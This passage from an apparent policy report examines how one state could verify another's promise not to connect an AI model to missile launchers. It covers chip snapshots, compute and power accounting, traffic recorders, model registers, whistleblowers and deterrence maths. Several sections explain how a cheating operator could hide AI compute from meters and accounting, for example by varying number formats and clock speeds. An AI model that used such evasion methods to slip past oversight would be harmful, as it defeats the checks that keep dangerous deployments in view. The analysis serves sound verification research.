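Clauses 5 and 7 make B's job easier. If $D(d)$ means "State A has declared deployment $d$", A is now promising

$$\forall d\,\bigl(R(d) \rightarrow (D(d) \land \neg F(d))\bigr)$$

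for M and its descendants. Without the duty to declare, B would have to find a copy of M and then trace its output to a launcher. With it, finding the copy is enough. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate in the same way, as a violation in itself.

They also list steps that B could take when the evidence is unclear: asking for an explanation, inspecting the suspicious site more closely, asking for tests that reveal more than usual, or demanding that A switch off some of its data centres during the investigation. A would never agree to switch off site S, because it would lose its early warning. B's best response is probably to raise its alert level again, which it can do without A's agreement.

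### Accounting for the chips

To check clause 5, B needs a way to find copies that A has not declared. Searching for the files is hopeless, but a copy of M has to run on chips, which are easier to count. B can therefore use compute accounting: if A can show that permitted work took up all the time its AI chips had available, none was left for a forbidden copy.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes an early and influential version, meant to catch large training runs that break agreed rules. In this scheme, firmware, the basic software built into a chip, pauses each AI chip at random moments, about once every ten days. It copies the weights in the chip's memory to storage and saves a hash of them where inspectors can find it. The moments have to be random, or the owner could swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot.

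The owner also keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and some intermediate versions of the weights. Inspectors pick chips at random, read the hashes and ask for the transcript that explains each one. They repeat only parts of the training run to check that the transcript is genuine, because repeating all of it would take as much computing as the original.

Shavit estimated that 232,000 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of $10^{25}$ operations anywhere among ten million chips within 30 days of its end. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that takes about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Smaller runs take many more inspections to catch. For an owner with 100,000 H100s, about 60 inspections a year would be enough to catch a run of $1.27 \times 10^{26}$ operations, but catching a run the size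 of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, would take about 24,300.

The scheme is designed to control how people train models, and it does much less to control how they use them. Shavit accepts that once someone has trained a forbidden model, they can copy its weights undetectably and run it on consumer hardware. He considers it unethical to police everybody's computers to prevent this. The firmware could take the same snapshots of models in use. But if A had permission to run M in a data centre, a snapshot of M there would look normal even if M's answers were going to a launcher.

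### Counting hours and measuring power

Baker and colleagues combine compute accounting with other checks in a plan with six layers:

- security features inside the AI chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

A complete version of any one layer should be able to verify compliance alone, so a cheat would have to get past all six.

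One way to do the accounting is to count the hours that the chips were running and compare them with the hours that the declared work needed:

$$\text{chip-hours explained} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per hour} \times \text{utilisation}}$$

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. It can be from below 1% to around 90%, and B has to estimate it. If B assumes 40% and A's engineers secretly reach 44%, they finish the declared work in 9% less time than B expects. At a busy site with 100,000 chips, that frees the equivalent of 9,000 chips. B could assume a higher figure to be safe, but then an honest operator with less efficient software couldn't explain all its hours.

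A power meter might help, since every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computing even a perfect meter would miss. The operator controls the clock speed, the number format and even the numbers in the calculation, and all of these affect how much energy an operation takes. Suppose a declared operation could plausibly use anything between $r_{\text{low}}$ and $r_{\text{high}}$ units of energy. The operator can do $C_{\text{dec}}$ declared operations as cheaply as possible and spend the energy it saves on hidden ones. The number of hidden operations is then at most

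$$\frac{(r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}})\,C_{\text{dec}} + \Delta E}{r_{\text{hid}}}$$

where $\Delta E$ is the uncertainty about the energy that fans, idle chips and other overheads use, and $r_{\text{hid}}$ is the least energy a hidden operation could take. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

On NVIDIA's A100 chips, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity for the period. The figure can exceed 1 because capacity is measured in the declared number format, and hidden work can use a simpler format that the chip handles twice as fast. A real cheat might not reach this worst case, but Kimpson and colleagues found a way to schedule work that hid at least 41% of capacity. Under the strictest extra conditions, which included letting the verifier re-run the declared work at the same chip settings, the worst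 case fell to 5.9%. All these figures assume that the declared work took place, which somebody would have to check separately.

### Explaining everything that goes in and out

Power meters measure how much computing took place, but B cares more about what it was for. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, tries to make the data entering and leaving a group of chips explain what the chips were doing. The working paper, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in June 2026, builds on the traffic recorder that Cankaya and colleagues proposed. The system would work in five steps:

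1. Guards and sensors isolate a group of chips, so that data can enter or leave only through lines with recorders on them. The recorders hash all the traffic, and both states keep the hashes.
2. State A stores the traffic itself and writes a list of which hashes belong to which job.
3. State B later picks some hashes at random. A enters the matching data into a sealed facility on its own premises, which contains one set of computers that A trusts and another that B trusts.
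4. Each set checks the data against the hashes and re-runs the job on the model that A declared, to see whether it gives the recorded output.
5. Each set then checks whether the job was allowed. The two sets compare their verdicts, and only a verdict they agree on leaves the facility.

If A can't produce the data, it fails the test. If a re-run gives a different result, or the two sets of computers disagree, an investigation follows. Because only a random sample of jobs needs re-running, Cankaya hopes the system could cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

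*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a similar system. Like the leak detector for weights, it re-runs a permitted computation and measures how well it predicts each word that leaves, which limits what a cheat could smuggle out. Here the hidden data would be the results of undeclared work. The re-run could take place on A's computers inside an enclosure that B controls, or the other way round. A third option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation took place as claimed and reveals nothing else about it.

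Most of this has only been proposed. Cankaya calls the system a draft and asks readers to find its mistakes, and the plan for measuring unexplained information includes only a sketch of a prototype. Re-running jobs is further along. At a workshop in May 2026, Roy Rinberg presented a prototype that overcomes the small differences between runs, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by FAR.AI, a research organisation that co-hosted the event. The report also says that zero-knowledge proofs have become much faster in the past two years, and that proving in real time what a leading model computed is increasingly plausible in the coming years. But it says many of the workshop's approaches are not ready for use at scale.

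Proofs about training are less developed. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) notes that rules based on training compute still depend on developers' own reports because nobody has a technical way to verify them.

All these systems also need a complete list of chips. Cankaya and colleagues exclude hidden data centres from the scope of their design, and accounting at declared sites would not find them.

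### What a 1% gap could hide

Suppose the accounting works much better than a power meter could, and leaves only 1% of the chip time unexplained at a site with 100,000 chips. That equals 1,000 chips running all the time. If a copy of M needs 64 chips to answer quickly, the unexplained time could hide 15 copies ($1{,}000 / 64 \approx 15.6$), and B is worried about just one.

The same gap is too small for a large training run. If each chip can do $10^{15}$ operations a second and the software achieves 40% of that, 1,000 chips would need about eight years to do $10^{26}$ operations, the level above which the United States briefly required developers to report a training run. A run a tenth of that size would still take more than nine months. Accounting that is good enough for an agreement about training could therefore be almost useless for one about connections.

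The problem gets worse as models need less hardware to run. M's weights fit on sixteen H100s, or four after compression, and a small student model needs only one.

| Chips per copy | Copies that 1% of the site could hide | Copies that 5.9% could hide |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 15 | 92 |
| 16 | 62 | 368 |
| 4 | 250 | 1,475 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 5,900 |

The last column uses Kimpson and colleagues' best result for power meters, on the assumption that it would hold for a whole site of newer chips.

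To rule out even one 64-chip copy running all the time, B would have to account for more than 99.93% of the site's chip time. But A could load M onto 64 chips for only an hour during a crisis, which is longer than a missile takes to arrive. This would use 64 of the site's 72 million chip-hours that month, less than one part in a million.

Baker and colleagues describe a plan for much larger activities, so this is not a failure by the plan's own standards. They think recorders on the lines between chips, and security features in the chips themselves, might be precise enough to control small deployments too, because these deal with the code and data directly.

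### A register of models and permitted uses

B could also ask A to keep a register of which models may run and what each may do. Cankaya gives an example of such rules for an agreement between the United States and China. Developers would register hashes of every version of a model during and after training. Each system would need approval before anyone used it, even inside the company that made it. A separate list would set out forbidden uses, such as fraud or secret influence campaigns.

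The register for M might contain one entry, allowing it to analyse radar data at site S for the officers on duty. Inspectors could enforce this by re-running a sample of jobs, which would make it fairly easy to tell whether an approved model produced the output. But Cankaya considers an approved model doing forbidden work to be the hardest violation to catch, and this is what B fears. If a launch computer sent M a radar track and M returned "hostile", the records would show a registered model doing its usual job, and a re-run would match.

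The register would therefore have to list who receives M's answers as well as what M does. Inspectors could compare the addresses in the traffic with the list and visit some of the computers at those addresses. B could also search the stored traffic again later with better software. A later search would be too late to stop a launch, but A would probably have to test a secret link many times before relying on it, and the tests would leave traces.

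Chips, rather than inspectors, could enforce the register. Baker and colleagues describe chips that slow down unless they regularly receive a signed licence, which the verifier issues after checking what they have been running. As the verifier, B could disable A's chips by withholding licences, and A would be unlikely to accept that for the chips running its early-warning system. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that a small, known group of A's own chips could issue the licences while B only watches that group's communications. B would learn which chips were running but could not switch them off.

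Either version needs chips whose security A cannot defeat. Chips already in use probably do not meet that standard, and Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing four million H100s at $120 billion. The security features can also go out of date. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that if cryptographers stop trusting a method built into a chip, the owner has to replace the hardware.

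### Limits built into the model

Every exact copy of M would contain any limit inside M's weights, so B would not need to find the copies. Scher and Thiergart suggest that countries could design their AI systems to follow agreed principles, such as refusing to help break international agreements. In 2024 they thought this was probably feasible for the models of the time, with a few years of substantial effort. They expected it to be much harder with future systems, because it amounts to the general problem of making an AI system reliably do what people intend.

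Such a rule has an additional weakness for M. A launch computer needs M only to label a track as hostile, not to write a launch order. M would be unable to detect how its answer was used, so it could follow its principles and still set off a launch.

A developer can also leave dangerous knowledge out of a model, for instance by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. Inspectors might be able to check this. Shavit lists code for exploiting security flaws among the things they could look for in the training data. But a capable model might still work out some of what was left out.

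This approach would do little for M, because the knowledge it needs to recognise an incoming missile would also make it useful to a launch system. A could leave out the format of launch commands, but an engineer could make up for that with a short program. Further training can also undo limits of either kind.

### People who know about the copies

People would have to build a secret link, and some of them might reveal it. Baker and colleagues describe how a whistleblower programme could work between rival states. A would regularly send the engineers who worked on M to an office that B controlled. All visits would be the same length, so A could not tell who had reported something. Each engineer could read what A had declared about that engineer's work, on a screen that neither state's representatives could see, and then tell B whether it was true.

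The states could offer rewards too. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines that result from their reports. For an engineer at a missile base, a guarantee of asylum might matter more than money. But rewards could encourage false reports, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when other evidence confirms the report.

An engineer who wants to keep the secret may still reveal it in an interview by contradicting a colleague. A can reduce that risk by coaching its staff or by telling each of them very little. B should also expect A to leave some people off the list of relevant staff. Publications and social media could help B find them, and interviewees might mention them.

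How well either method works depends heavily on how many people know about a violation. By Baker and colleagues' count, OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with work on its first Gemini models. If each person who knew about a violation had a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be 99.7% if 287 people knew ($1 - 0.98^{287}$) and 18% if ten did.

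The 2% is invented, and the real figure would probably be lower for staff vetted by a military security service. Copying M onto some servers might take fewer than ten people, but connecting it to a launch system would take more. If fifty people knew, the probability of a report would be 64% on the same assumptions. So B has a better chance of hearing about the connection than about the copy. That chance may fall as AI systems take over more of the engineering, though people will still have to approve the work and guard the building.

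### Three kinds of promise against four evasions

| | Deployment-level: site S | Receiving-system: the launchers | Model-level: M everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy at another site | Outside the promise | Inspectors could find the link at the launcher, whatever model is behind it | A breach, which B might detect at a declared data centre |
| Fine-tuned variant | Outside the promise, unless it runs at S | As for a copy | A breach, but lineage tests need access to the variant |
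| Student model | Outside the promise, unless it counts as part of the deployment at S | As for a copy | A breach under clause 3, but proof depends on A's training records |
| Small hidden installation | Outside the promise | As for a copy, unless it acts through forged orders or advice | A breach that chip accounting would probably miss, leaving staff and spies |
| What A has to reveal | The rooms, cables and traffic at one military site | Parts of its launch system, and perhaps its chain of command | Its data centres, military uses of AI, training records and staff |
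| Readiness | Visits could start now; reliable attestation and traffic recorders need more work | Inspectors could check switches and wiring now, if A let them in; checks on software need more work | Interviews could start now; most of the technology needs years of work |

The model-level promise forbids all four evasions and is the hardest to verify. Even the draft for M relies on inspecting the launchers, because a link at a launcher is easier to find than a copy of M on a few chips.

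### Would a state reveal this much?

A has good reasons to refuse the model-level promise. Clause 5 would give B a list of the military sites that depend on M, which B could use to choose targets to attack or hack. Clause 6 would let B's engineers into data centres that hold A's most valuable commercial secrets. If A asked for a similar promise in return, B would have to accept the same inspections, and its own generals would raise the same objections. Harack and colleagues expect severe political resistance to detailed rules for AI in weapons. If B insists on full coverage, it may get no agreement.

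Some of this secrecy could be given up. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, even though this also made the bases easier to target. Sealed facilities would let B check an answer without reading it. But a sealed facility cannot hide that a site exists or how busy it is, and B could learn something about A's plans from a sudden rise in traffic at S.

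Partial coverage could still be worth having, because B does not need to make cheating impossible. Cankaya uses a simple rule from research on cryptography. Let $q$ be the chance that A gets caught, $L$ what it would lose if that happened, and $G$ what it expects to gain by cheating. A government that wants to appear honest has no reason to cheat if

$$q \times L > G$$

Suppose A would lose three times as much from getting caught as it could gain by cheating. B then needs more than a one in three chance of catching it. A single check with a 20% chance would not deter A, but three such checks, if independent, would together have a 49% chance ($1 - 0.8^3$), which would. B could try to reach that level with some launcher inspections, accounting at the largest data centres and staff interviews, without knowing where every copy of M was.

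The checks have to cover whichever method A would use. If A could run a student model on one chip at a base that B never visits, accounting at the large data centres would not raise $q$. Partial coverage would still make A's plan harder, since A would have to manage with a weaker model, fewer engineers and less testing. These restrictions might also make the secret system more likely to malfunction, which is bad for B as well.

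A's losses depend on how B responds to unclear evidence. A failed hash could mean cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that changed one bit in a chip's memory. If A can always blame a fault, $L$ is small, but if B treats every fault as a breach, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya therefore wants the states to test the system for false alarms in advance and to agree on how to investigate them.

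$L$ also changes with the political situation. In peacetime, A might lose trade, allies and the agreement itself if B exposed a secret link. A government that expects a war within days has much less to lose from getting caught, so partial coverage deters A more from building a link in peacetime than from switching one on in a crisis.
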